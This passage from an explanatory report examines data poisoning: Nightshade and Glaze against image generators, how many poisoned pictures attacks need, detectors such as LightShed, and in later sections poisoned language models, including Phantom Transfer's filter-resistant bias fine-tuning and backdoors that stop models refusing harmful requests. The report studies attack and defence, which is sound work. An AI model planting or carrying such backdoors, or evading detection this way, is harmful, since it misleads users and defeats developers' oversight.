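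So the poison probably wasn't heavily outnumbered during the update, at least for most concepts. The result is still impressive, because SDXL had already learned these concepts from a much larger collection. But it doesn't show that 100 poisoned pictures would be enough in an update of several million. *SeFi-Image* describes a second round of training that used 9 million pairs. With the same mix of subjects, that would include about 9,400 pictures related to dragons.

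Experiments with wrong captions also suggest that smaller updates can be poisoned with fewer mismatched pairs. Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 mismatched pairs in an update of 100,000 (0.5–1%). Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues used updates of only 12,500 pictures, with 125 mismatched pairs (1%) for each concept they attacked. SDXL then failed to draw the poisoned concepts 93% of the time, and FLUX, a newer generator, failed every time.

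The comparison isn't exact because Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues attacked 25 concepts at once, so a quarter of their training data was poisoned. They also measured success differently. Still, corrupting a model through a small update seems to take fewer poisoned pictures, and this may apply to Nightshade too.

For a model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues measured the effect of clean data directly. They counted how many poisoned pictures it took to reach a 90% success rate for concepts with different numbers of clean pictures. On average it took about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept:

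poisoned pictures needed ≈ 0.02 × clean pictures related to the concept

For "dragon" in the full LAION-Aesthetics collection, this gives 0.02 × 624,000, or about 12,500 poisoned pictures. The table repeats the calculation for two of the datasets described earlier, assuming dragons are equally common in each.

| Size of the training set | Clean pictures related to dragons | Poisoned pictures needed |
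|---|---|---|
| 103.8 million (Aubin and colleagues) | 108,000 | 2,200 |
| 600 million (LAION-Aesthetics) | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| 1.3 billion (*Mage-Flow*) | 1.35 million | 27,000 |

These numbers are extrapolations. The 2% figure comes from a model trained on 1 million pairs, and nobody in these experiments trained one on hundreds of millions of pairs to check it. The same share of poison might have a stronger or weaker effect on a larger model.

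By the same rule, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures would be enough only for a concept with fewer than 5,000 related pictures, which is less than 0.001% of a collection of 600 million. Fewer than 100 might therefore be enough when a model is trained from scratch if the target is very obscure, such as a little-known artist's name or an unusual breed of animal, but not if the target is dogs, cars or dragons.

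Aubin and colleagues filtered their training data and kept only about 3.6% of the pairs they started with. If poisoned pictures survived at that rate, artists would have to publish about 60,000 to get 2,200 into the final dataset. Good artwork might survive more often, because the filters favour attractive pictures.

Even 12,500 pictures would be only 0.002% of the full collection, far below the share that earlier research on classifiers had led people to expect. One artist could hardly make that many pictures of dragons, but a large online community could.

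### When many concepts are poisoned at once

Several attacks can work in the same model. In an example from Shan's dissertation, one set of pictures poisoned "dog" and another poisoned "fantasy art", and neither interfered with the other. But when Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts, the model began to fail on everything, including prompts unrelated to the poisoned concepts.

They measured this with FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones and gives a lower score when they are more alike. The score rose from 15.0 for the clean model to 39.6. Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later examined the effect more closely and called it "implosion". They avoided FID because other researchers had found that it measured visual quality poorly, and used CLIP to check whether each picture matched its prompt.

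The Nightshade paper updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pictures, with 40 poisoned pictures for each attacked concept. The table shows how often the model correctly drew concepts that were not poisoned.

| Concepts poisoned | Share of the update that was poisoned | Success after wrong captions | Success after Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 66% | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 44% | 63% |
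| 500 | 40% | 34% | 55% |

Nightshade did less damage than wrong captions, but both attacks harmed the whole model. With 500 concepts poisoned by Nightshade, the model did slightly worse on unpoisoned concepts than on poisoned ones, so it was no longer just replacing one thing with another. Ding and colleagues found that many pictures had become incoherent.

This result is less surprising than the attack on a single prompt because so much of the data was poisoned. Each concept took only 40 pictures, but poisoning 250 concepts took 10,000, or 20% of the update. That is about the share that older research gave for general damage to a classifier. Nightshade may spoil one concept efficiently, but damaging a whole model still seems to take a lot of poisoned data.

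Ding and colleagues explain the collapse by treating training as an attempt to match two maps, one of words and one of pictures. On good maps, "dog" is close to "wolf", and pictures of dogs are close to pictures of wolves. Each poisoned concept connects a place on one map to the wrong place on the other. The model can learn a few exceptions, but hundreds conflict with each other and with the clean data, so it ends up with something like an average of incompatible pictures, which may not look like anything.

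They measure this conflict with a number called alignment difficulty:

difficulty = 0.8 × (average distance between a picture and its caption) + 0.2 × (average mismatch between distances on the two maps)

For the clean update, the first average was 0.514 and the second was 0.149, so the difficulty was 0.441. With 500 concepts poisoned by wrong captions, the difficulty rose to 0.592. The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, some ways of poisoning more concepts increase the difficulty. It only conjectures that a large enough increase makes a model collapse, and it gives no threshold.

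The measure tracks damage well within each kind of attack, but less well between them. Nightshade on 500 concepts had a difficulty of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for wrong captions on 100 concepts, yet the model produced fewer usable pictures after the Nightshade attack. This is possibly because Ding and colleagues calculated the distances with a general-purpose encoder instead of the generator's own. Nightshade's changes are designed to mislead the generator's encoder, so a different encoder could easily miss much of their effect.

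The collapse also occurred when the researchers trained a model from scratch on 150,000 pictures. Updates with wrong captions damaged Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL even faster than they damaged version 1.5. The collapse did not occur with CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in only ten categories. They think a model can learn ten wrong connections without much trouble because it has so few words and pictures to confuse.

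Later work has treated implosion as an established problem. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent it, so that attackers can plant backdoors for many concepts in one generator without degrading its normal images. Implosion is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because the developer would notice the failure and could restore an earlier version of the model.

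### The tool that artists use

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free program. An artist using it has less control than the attacker in the paper, who can choose the most suitable pictures and captions from a large collection. The artist has only their own work and can't know whether anyone will collect it or keep its caption.

The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* asks the artist to choose one word, or tag, for the main subject of each picture. The program suggests a tag, which the artist can correct. The guide recommends putting the tag in the picture's alt text, in a caption or near the picture, so that a model is more likely to connect the tag with the picture.

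According to the guide, the attack is strongest if the program alters every picture of a subject in the same way, for example by making all cars look like cows to a model. People who have never met could then contribute to the same attack. If one person's cars looked like cows and another's looked like hats, the poison would be much less consistent and therefore less effective.

Artists can also choose how strongly to alter a picture. Stronger changes are more effective but easier to see. The guide says a lower setting is acceptable and advises artists not to label the pictures as poisoned, because developers could then easily filter them out.

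This advice is hard to reconcile with using Nightshade as a deterrent, which works only if developers know that some pictures are poisoned but not which ones. Shan told Keegan that the aim was to give companies a reason to work with artists instead of taking their pictures. He added that if a company detected and removed the altered pictures, the artists would also win in a sense, since the company wouldn't be training on their work.

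That second kind of success is more modest and doesn't require the poison to damage anything. It also applies only to pictures that companies collect in future, and Shan confirmed to Keegan that Nightshade does nothing about those already in a company's dataset. He expected companies to keep collecting new material, because a model can't stay up to date with old data.

The same method could serve people with other aims. Keegan raised two examples from the paper. A carmaker could try to make generators draw its cars when someone asks for a luxury car, or a film studio could make them draw generic characters in place of its own. Shan acknowledged possible collateral damage but thought it worth accepting to give artists a way to fight back.

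### How Glaze differs

The same laboratory makes another free program, Glaze, which people often confuse with Nightshade. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. VentureBeat reports in *Nightshade the free tool that poisons AI models is now available* that the team designed Glaze to be defensive and Nightshade to be "an offensive tool".

*Glaze* (2023) describes a person who collects an artist's work and uses it to fine-tune a generator that someone else trained. The artist can interfere by altering the pictures before posting them. According to Shan's dissertation, Glaze first makes a copy of an artwork in a different style, then computes a small change to the original that brings its style features close to the copy's while limiting how noticeable the change is.

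The model still detects the same subject in the artwork. Scientific American gives the example of bubbly, cartoonish illustrations that a model might interpret as closer to Picasso's cubism. Someone who trains a model on these illustrations and asks for a picture in the artist's style gets one in a different style.

Both programs use small perturbations to mislead a model that trains on the pictures, so Glaze is also data poisoning in the technical sense. They differ mainly in who they affect:

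| | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How a model represents one artist's style | How a model represents a subject or a type of art |
| Training it is meant to disrupt | Fine-tuning on that artist's work | General training or updates on pictures from many sources |
| Who may notice | Someone trying to copy the artist | Anyone who uses the poisoned generator |
| Direct benefit to one artist | Makes the style harder to copy | Little, unless many others take part |

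Glaze can help an artist working alone because, as Ding and colleagues note, a person who copies a style may fine-tune a model on only a few pictures. If the artist has treated all of them, the entire fine-tuning set is poisoned. The same pictures would be a negligible part of a general model's training data.

Glaze, like Nightshade, has a stronger effect when it changes an image more visibly. Shan's dissertation reports that artists became less willing to post their work as the changes grew larger. In the dissertation's tests, Glaze still protected artists when they had treated only part of the work that the copier collected, or when the copier used a different image encoder.

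Nightshade and Glaze address different threats, so the team recommends using both. The programs interfere with each other somewhat, so artists should finish any resizing or watermarking first, then run Nightshade and finally Glaze, according to the University of Chicago's guide.

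## Whether Nightshade works against a trainer who resists

A developer who knows about Nightshade can try to remove the altered pictures before training. Nightshade got past the general-purpose filters that Shan and colleagues tried, but LightShed, a detector that other researchers later built for such tools, was very effective against it. Artists may still benefit if the developer discards the pictures it detects instead of cleaning them and training on them.

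### Ordinary filters

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against their attack, using 300 poisoned pictures. One defence filters out pictures with a high training loss, which measures how far a model's prediction is from the correct answer. An altered picture of a dog should have a high loss in a clean model, because its caption mentions a dog while its features resemble a cat's. But many harmless web pictures also have a high loss, because they are unusual or poorly captioned. When set to discard 10% of clean pictures, the filter caught only 47% of the poisoned ones.

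Catching nearly half of the poison is less useful than it sounds:

poisoned pictures left = poisoned pictures collected × (1 − true positive rate)

Of 300 poisoned pictures, 300 × 0.53 = 159 would get past the filter. That is plenty, since in the earlier tests on SDXL the attack succeeded 85% of the time with 100 poisoned pictures and 96% with 200. It still worked 70–80% of the time with only 50, and a filter would have to catch more than 83% of the 300 to leave fewer than that. In an update of 100,000 pictures, the filter that catches 47% would also discard about 10,000 clean ones, or roughly 70 for each poisoned picture it caught.

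Another common filter uses a separate model to score how well each picture matches its caption. It caught 89% of the wrongly captioned pictures in the simple attack. Against Nightshade it caught 47%, again while discarding 10% of clean pictures. The altered pixels mislead the generator's image encoder but have much less effect on the scoring model, which mostly still detects a dog and approves a caption that mentions one.

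Rewriting the captions fails for the same reason. When Shan and colleagues replaced every caption with one written by a captioning model, the attack's success fell by less than six percentage points. This matters because machine-written captions are now common and stop the simple attack.

A developer could in principle use this difference between models to detect poisoned images. If the generator's own encoder places a picture near cats but a captioning model describes a dog, the picture is suspicious. A filter that flags such disagreements might do better than either model alone, though it would also flag some ordinary pictures.

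Shan and colleagues also looked for pictures that would push the model's weights in an unusual direction during training. This caught less than 32% of the poisoned pictures, which would leave more than 200 of the 300.

The remaining check counts how often each concept appears in the captions and looks for sudden increases. It might work on a small update. If 100,000 pictures normally include about 104 related to dragons, adding 300 poisoned ones would nearly quadruple the number. But in a collection of 600 million, the estimated 12,500 poisoned pictures needed would add only 2% to the 624,000 clean dragon pictures. A new film about dragons could easily cause a larger rise. Even when the count looks odd, it doesn't show which pictures are poisoned.

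Combining filters would help somewhat. If the loss and caption filters made independent mistakes, together they would miss about 84 of the 300 poisoned pictures and remove 19% of the clean data. Those 84 pictures are still enough for the attack to succeed most of the time against SDXL.

Developers' prospects therefore seemed poor when Nightshade appeared. "We don't yet know of robust defenses against these attacks," said Vitaly Shmatikov, who later worked on the study of planted Reddit comments, in AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. But these filters all check for generally suspicious data, and none had been trained to recognize Nightshade's changes.

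### How LightShed detects the change

Anyone can download Nightshade, including the companies it targets. A developer can run a clean picture through the program and subtract the original from the result to get the exact change. By repeating this with many pictures, the developer can collect enough examples to train a detector.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used this approach against Nightshade, Glaze and other tools. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how the detector works:

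1. The researchers make pairs of clean and altered pictures.
2. They train an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. Most autoencoders rebuild the whole picture, but this one learns to ignore the subject and rebuild only the change.
3. Given a new picture, the autoencoder produces an estimate of the change. If the picture is clean, the estimate should be nearly blank.
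4. The program measures how much variation the estimate contains. If the amount is above a threshold, the program flags the picture and subtracts the estimate from it.

The measure of variation in the last step is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the estimate that has a particular value, and Σ means adding the results for all the values. For a completely blank estimate, H is 0. If half of the estimate is 0, a quarter is +5 and a quarter is −5, H is 1.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 the program would flag the picture. If Nightshade had raised one pixel's brightness from 120 to 125 and the autoencoder estimated the change as 4, subtracting it would give 121. (These values are invented.) This doesn't fully restore the original, but removing most of the change could be enough to stop it from misleading the encoder.

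In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade, missing about one in 5,000. It wrongly flagged no clean pictures, though that may not hold across hundreds of millions of web pictures. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removed the changes effectively and that a single trained model could recognise pictures altered by different tools.

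Changing Nightshade's settings is unlikely to provide much protection by itself, because a developer can make training pairs at every setting. The University of Chicago's guide mentions a job that should take 20 minutes on a computer without a suitable graphics processor. If each picture took that long, one computer would need about 139 days to make 10,000 pairs, but a hundred computers would need less than two days.

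### Why the change is recognisable

Martin and colleagues used LightShed to study why the changes Glaze and Nightshade make to pictures are detectable. They found that the changes have a regular structure and follow the picture's content, rather than being random noise. This helps hide them from people but also gives a detector a pattern to learn.

They also found that applying one tool after the other made the detectable structure stronger. Artists who follow the University of Chicago's advice to use both programs may therefore make their pictures easier to detect.

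The detection rate may be lower outside the original tests. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, apparently of the study by Martin and colleagues, LightShed detected 93.8% of Nightshade pictures and 50% of Glaze pictures. The sample may have been very small, since 15 out of 16 is also 93.8%. But if the lower rate is accurate, about 6% of Nightshade pictures would get past the detector, compared with 0.02% at the original rate of 99.98%.

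The table uses the earlier formula to show, for each rate, how many poisoned pictures the collected data would have to contain for 100 or 12,500 to survive. The best-known SDXL experiment used about 100, and 12,500 is the estimate for dragons in a model trained from scratch on 600 million pictures.

| Share of poison caught | Left out of 300 | Needed for 100 to survive | Needed for 12,500 to survive |
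|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 100 | 12,500 |
| 32% (unusual effect on weights) | 204 | 150 | 18,000 |
| 47% (high loss or poor caption match) | 159 | 190 | 24,000 |
| 93.8% (LightShed, OwnYourAI's figure) | 19 | 1,600 | 200,000 |
| 99.98% (LightShed, original tests) | Fewer than 1 | 500,000 | 62.5 million |

At LightShed's lower detection rate, a large and well-organised community might still succeed. At the higher rate, the community would need about a hundred times as many poisoned dragon pictures as there are clean pictures related to dragons in the whole collection. The calculation assumes the detector's misses are random. If it regularly missed one kind of picture, artists could concentrate on that kind.

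Nightshade's designers might be able to make the changes less regular. The attack needs altered pictures of dogs to end up in a consistent place in feature space, but many different pixel patterns might put them there. Martin and colleagues suggest exploring changes that are more random and less evenly spread over the picture. However, irregular changes may be easier to see, and artists also want the picture to look good.

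### Cleaning pictures without a special detector

A developer can also clean every picture without checking whether anyone has altered it. An early method called IMPRESS searches for a version of the picture that stays close to the original pixels but hardly changes when it passes through an image generator's encoder and decoder. According to Martin and colleagues, IMPRESS partly suppressed changes like Glaze's, though later work, including some by Shan, disputed how well it would work in realistic conditions.

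Hönig and colleagues presented a simpler method, noisy upscaling, at a machine learning conference in 2025. It adds random noise to a picture, then runs the picture through a model that enlarges images and removes noise. The added noise masks much of the protective change, and the model removes both. Martin and colleagues report that this works best on pictures with flat shading and little texture, while busy textures hide the change better. In some cases, people couldn't reliably distinguish a cleaned picture from the unprotected original.

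A developer no longer needs even this much technical skill. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a written request as simple as "Denoise the image". They used four open models, including SDXL and FLUX, and a commercial one from OpenAI.

The open models encode the picture, add some noise and then remove it in steps. They learned from huge numbers of ordinary pictures, so as they rebuild this one they tend to leave out the odd patterns that a protection tool added. A setting called strength determines how much noise they add, from none at 0 to replacing the picture with random noise at 1. A user needs a value high enough to destroy the protection but low enough to keep the subject and style.

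Pleimling and colleagues ran eight case studies on six kinds of protection, including watermarks and tools against deepfakes. One of the protections they tested was Mist, which, like Glaze, is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. People who compared the cleaned pictures preferred the team's results to LightShed's. For each case study, the team reports the result from the best of eight pairs of prompts, so someone who tried only one pair might do a little worse.

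Nightshade was not one of the six, and the method might not work as well on it. The open models begin by encoding the picture, and Nightshade is designed to mislead an image encoder. If a model encodes an altered dog as something close to a cat, the picture it rebuilds could keep part of the deception. A developer could get around this by choosing a model with a different encoder, which Nightshade's changes would probably affect less. Pleimling and colleagues did remove some protections built into a picture's encoded form, which suggests that starting from the encoding isn't always an obstacle.

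They also tried to design protections that would survive their own method, by including the cleaning model in the calculation that produces the changes to the picture. They did this for two tools, and the model still removed the protection easily. They think changes to broad areas of a picture might last longer than changes to fine detail. However, VINE, a watermark that already works this way, failed when they cropped 0.7% of the picture.

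### The artist has to move first

Pleimling and colleagues stress that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, before posting it. Someone can then save the file and wait years for a better way to clean it. Improving the tool later protects new work but not copies that other people already have. The researchers also found that larger and more advanced models removed protections better, so old pictures are likely to become easier to clean.

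The Chicago team warns on Nightshade's website that the tool is "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time", according to The American Genius. The team adds that Nightshade can evolve to keep up with countermeasures. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that cloaking tools "are not future-proof". Ben Zhao, a leader of the Chicago laboratory, compared digital security to a game of cat and mouse.

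According to the website, Nightshade can keep up partly because it is an attack. Attackers often have an advantage because they can study a finished defence and look for a gap. With Nightshade, however, the model developer sees the altered pictures before deciding how to filter them. If the Chicago team released a stronger version, developers could download it and make new training pairs. Keeping the new version secret would prevent this, but few artists could then use it, and Nightshade needs many artists to take part.

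Countermeasures developed later do less damage to Nightshade than to Glaze in one respect. If someone breaks Glaze five years from now, they can copy the style of an artist whose old work is still online. Nightshade is meant to spoil training that happens now, and a later cleaning method can't repair a model that has already learned from the poison. The developer would have to retrain it or restore an earlier version.

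Nightshade doesn't seem to have changed much. University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) lists version 1.0.2, released in April 2024 to fix a problem on Mac computers, which was still the latest version in May 2026. The laboratory updated Glaze to resist a new attack, according to the home page *Glaze and Nightshade*, but as of September 2026 that page listed no comparable change to Nightshade. A program that combines the two was in development when Nightshade came out in January 2024, and the download page still listed it as coming "when ready".

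There is also little evidence about newer generators. Shan's dissertation, finished in August 2025, reports results for the same four models as the original paper, the newest of which date from 2023. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues attacked FLUX with wrong captions instead of Nightshade.

The laboratory has tried to address one of Nightshade's weaknesses. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reported that Stanley Wu, a doctoral student, was trying to mislead the models that write captions and hoped that this would complement Nightshade. Wu's team later published the attack. If a captioning model labeled an altered picture of a dog as a cat, a developer who replaced the original caption with the model's would add the poison. But like Nightshade, the attack depends on small changes to the picture, so a developer might be able to train a detector on examples of it too.

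### Raising the cost of unlicensed pictures

Nightshade's creators argue that it can succeed without ruining any model. In *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), they describe its purpose as "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data". Each picture a company takes without permission would then add a small cost, making licensing more attractive. Zhao said in *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, an episode of the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast, that the aim was to give copyright "a little bit of teeth".

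The argument is sensible, but the extra cost may be very small. Suppose a developer rents graphics processors for $2 an hour and each cleans one picture per second. Cleaning all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetics would take about 167,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $333,000. That is more than half the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion, but only about 0.06 cents per picture. Licensing the same pictures at one cent each would cost $6 million.

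A detector could lower the cost much further. If one processor could check 100 pictures a second, checking the whole collection would cost about $3,300, and the developer would have to discard or clean only the flagged pictures. These prices and speeds are guesses, but the actual cost would have to be far higher for Nightshade alone to make licensing the cheaper choice.

A developer who misses the poison might have to retrain the model, which could cost much more. That risk could deter a small company that doesn't want to build a detector. It matters less to a large company, which can test each new version of its model and keep using the old version until it is satisfied with the new one.

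The creators' other argument, made by Shan, is that artists also win, in a sense, when a company finds and removes their pictures. On this view, LightShed turns Nightshade into a "do not train" label that developers can read but people can't easily see. Such a label would have one advantage over robots.txt, because it stays with the picture when someone copies it to another website.

This works only if developers respect the label. A company that honours artists' wishes could already follow a website's rules or an opt-out list, while one that ignores them has an incentive to clean the picture and use it. Removal is therefore a more serious problem for artists than detection, though a company that cleaned pictures might find it harder to claim it didn't know the artist objected.

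In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster similarly warns that companies may still train on the work of artists who use Nightshade. The researchers say they built LightShed to encourage better protection, not to attack artists, and they hope the two sides can improve together. According to LightShed's project page, they share the code only on request, for research. But a company with a competent machine learning team could probably build something similar from the published description.

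Companies also have legal reasons to license pictures. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* reports that Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images offered to protect users of their image generators from legal claims only when they were sure they had the right to use all the training pictures. In 2025 Getty Images was suing Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, and Disney and Universal were suing Midjourney. Lawsuits like these could cost a developer far more than a detector would. If licensing becomes more common, it will therefore be difficult to tell how much Nightshade contributed.

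### Downloads and damage

Nightshade was popular with artists. More than 250,000 people downloaded it in its first five days, according to The American Genius. By March 2025 it had more than 2 million downloads and Glaze had another 5 million, according to Chicago magazine. A few months later, LightShed's project page listed 8.8 million for the two tools combined.

Nightshade's download figures don't measure how many altered pictures artists posted or how many ended up in a training set. Some people download a program twice or never use it. Nightshade also changes only one concept per picture, so artists spread their effort over many subjects.

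Still, 2 million downloads could plausibly produce enough poison to work against a developer who takes no precautions. For 12,500 poisoned dragons to end up in a collection of 600 million pictures, one would have to get in for every 160 downloads. If filters for quality and duplicates kept only 3.6% of pictures, as in the dataset that Aubin and colleagues built, artists would have to post about 350,000 poisoned dragons, or one for every six downloads. That seems unlikely for dragons but less so for a subject that many artists draw, such as a girl, which is one of the guide's examples. However, a common subject also has more clean pictures to counteract the poison.

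AIPressRoom reports that Zhao made a similar point when Nightshade was announced, saying he expected an attacker to need thousands of samples to do real damage to the larger models, which train on billions of pictures. He meant this as reassurance about misuse, but artists would need just as many samples to do the same damage.

Chicago magazine's long profile of the laboratory doesn't name any commercial generator that Nightshade has damaged. Nightshade could still have had an effect, since a company that found the poison would have little reason to announce it, and a slight decline in how well a model draws one subject might look like an ordinary flaw. But if Nightshade had made a popular generator draw cows when people asked for cars, users would have noticed and shared the pictures.

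Some artists are more optimistic. Kim Van Deun, the Belgian illustrator whose email first alerted the laboratory to the problem, prefers Nightshade to Glaze for her own uploads and expects it to have more impact.

Researchers could look for smaller effects, because anyone can study what Nightshade does. They could run it on pictures of cars, dogs and hats to find out which concept it moves each one toward. They could then produce images of the same subjects with successive versions of a commercial generator and measure whether the results drift in those directions. If cars gradually became more like cows, and other vehicles changed less the further they were from cars in feature space, that would be a recognisable sign of Nightshade.

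## Detecting poisoned text, poisoned models and tampered weights

Foerster and colleagues could train LightShed on examples of Nightshade's changes, but a developer protecting a language model rarely has samples of the planted text. The possible checks depend on what the defender has. A developer can search the training text, while someone who downloads a finished model usually has only the weights. Detection is easiest for someone who can compare the model with a trusted original.

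### Searching the training text

A basic precaution is to delete duplicates and near-duplicates from the training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and several American and allied cybersecurity agencies, recommends this mainly because duplicates make models worse in general. It also prevents an attacker from gaining influence over a model by posting one page 10,000 times. It does little against poisoned documents that differ from one another, such as the gibberish and the false vaccine articles described earlier.

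Quality filters have a similar weakness. They would probably catch the gibberish but not the notes about software fixes that Hu and colleagues used.

Outlier detectors look for items that don't resemble the rest of the data, typically by giving each document a position in feature space and flagging those far from the others. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three text anomaly detectors, along with a language model that judged each example's quality, on examples contributed for fine-tuning. The detectors examined the instructions, the responses or both. Most of these setups caught no poisoned examples. Such methods can miss a false or manipulative document if its style and subject are ordinary.

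Influence methods estimate how much a training item contributed to a model's behavior. A developer who has noticed a bad answer could use one to find the documents that contributed to it. These methods are less helpful when nobody has noticed anything wrong. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent method that uses influence to judge whether a model is compromised, but that method doesn't identify the trigger.

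The allied agencies also suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but the Pravda network already has about 150. Such a rule would also discard accurate information that only one specialist site publishes.

### Poison that survives filtering

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built poison that a developer can't reliably filter out even after learning exactly how the attacker made it. To make models favour the United Kingdom, they did the following:

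1. They told a "teacher" model to love the United Kingdom and had it give short answers to ordinary requests from a public collection of 52,000.
2. They deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" or "sterling".
3. They had a second model rate each remaining answer three times for any sign of affection for the country, and deleted the answer if any rating was above zero.
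4. They fine-tuned other models on the rest.

The surviving examples look harmless. One converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°", and another describes an API as "A software intermediary." Models trained on them still came to favour the United Kingdom. The method also worked for other targets. When Draganov and colleagues made Ronald Reagan the target and asked three other models to name a favourite, the models named him in 6%, 74% and 96% of their answers, compared with none after training on clean data.

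The researchers then tried 11 defences. In one, a language model was given a full description of the attack and removed suspicious examples. It reasonably deleted a reply beginning "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party checklist that mentioned bin liners, but the attack still worked with the remaining examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. A third used a classifier trained on poisoned examples, which had to sort items into five groups and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Four more looked for outliers. No defence consistently stopped the attack, though one of the 11 was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random and was not expected to work.

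The result is a serious problem for anyone who fine-tunes a model on a dataset from an untrusted supplier, but it is less alarming for text from the web. By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000, so adding clean data should weaken the attack.

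As a general defence, the allied agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison. That advice suits this attack but not the rare triggers that Souly and colleagues tested.

### Checking claims against trusted knowledge

A developer could instead check whether the text is true, but people can't do this for a whole dataset. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. Checking a billion documents at one minute each would take one person more than 8,000 years of full-time work.

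The medical poisoning study automated part of the task with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program can check a medical claim against these links and flag it if the graph doesn't support it. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, the check had 91.9% sensitivity to harmful content from poisoned models, meaning it missed about one harmful item in 12.

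This check screens a model's answers, not its training text, so it can stop a false claim whether the claim came from poison, an honest mistake in the data or the model's own invention. But the graph has to contain the relevant facts. The check may find no support for a true discovery made last month, and few subjects outside medicine have comparable databases. A developer could run the same kind of check on medical documents before training, though the 91.9% figure might not hold for long articles.

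### When most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector will mostly flag clean items if poison is rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean items and catches 99.98% of poisoned ones, the rate LightShed achieved on Nightshade images. In a dataset of a billion items, 10,000 of them poisoned, it would flag about a million clean items and 9,998 poisoned ones. No text detector described here is nearly that accurate.

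poisoned items flagged = 10,000 × 0.9998 = 9,998

clean items flagged = 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

share of flags that are right = 9,998 ÷ (9,998 + 999,990) ≈ 1%

The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. The last row uses the rates Shan and colleagues reported for two ordinary filters against Nightshade.

| Poison caught | Clean items flagged | Poisoned items left | Clean items lost if all flags go | Flags that are right |
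|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 million | 1% |
| 99.98% | 0.001% | 2 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 47% | 10% | 5,300 | 100 million | 0.005% |

If a developer used the first detector to accuse people of poisoning, 99 out of 100 accusations would be wrong. Reviewing the flags by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about eight years. But a developer who only wants a clean model doesn't need to know which flags are right. Deleting every flagged page removes nearly all the poison and only 0.1% of the data, a small loss for a company that already discards most of what it collects.

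For such a developer, the share of poison that the detector misses matters more than the number of false alarms. The gibberish attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. To cut 10,000 poisoned documents to fewer than 100, a detector has to catch more than 99% of them. The 90% detector in the third row leaves 1,000, four times as many as the attack needed.

False alarms may also be concentrated in certain topics. A filter that flags 0.1% of all documents might flag half of the pages about an obscure drug, because they contain odd names and numbers. Deleting those pages could leave the model with too little information about the drug. If the planted pages were better written and passed the filter, the deletions could also raise the poison's share of what remained. The agencies describe filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor", which seems right for now.

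### Why benchmarks miss a narrow change

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't search its training text. They can test the model, but as with PoisonGPT, they don't know which fact to ask about. If an attacker has changed one of a million facts stored in a model, a benchmark with 1,000 questions about randomly chosen facts has a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if it does, one more wrong answer will look like an ordinary mistake.

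Hidden triggers are harder still to find by chance. Modern language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 33 trillion three-token sequences, which would take over 1,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. One trigger in the Microsoft study described below is five tokens long.

The medical study and PoisonGPT's ToxiGen score showed that benchmarks can miss a compromised model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested 1,025 falsehoods, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, concludes that benchmark results can't be a primary safety signal.

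Hughes and colleagues found a partial exception when they compared backdoored models with models given the same fine-tuning without the poison. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by as much as 10%. Backdoors that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while backdoors that made its tone negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning. However, they assume elsewhere that a defender has no clean version of the model, and without one it is hard to know what the score should have been.

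According to the allied agencies' rule of thumb for systems already in use, gradual changes in performance probably mean that real-world conditions have moved away from the training data, while abrupt, dramatic changes probably mean an attack. This rule might catch an attempt to wreck a model, but it is a poor guide to targeted poisoning, which may not change overall performance.

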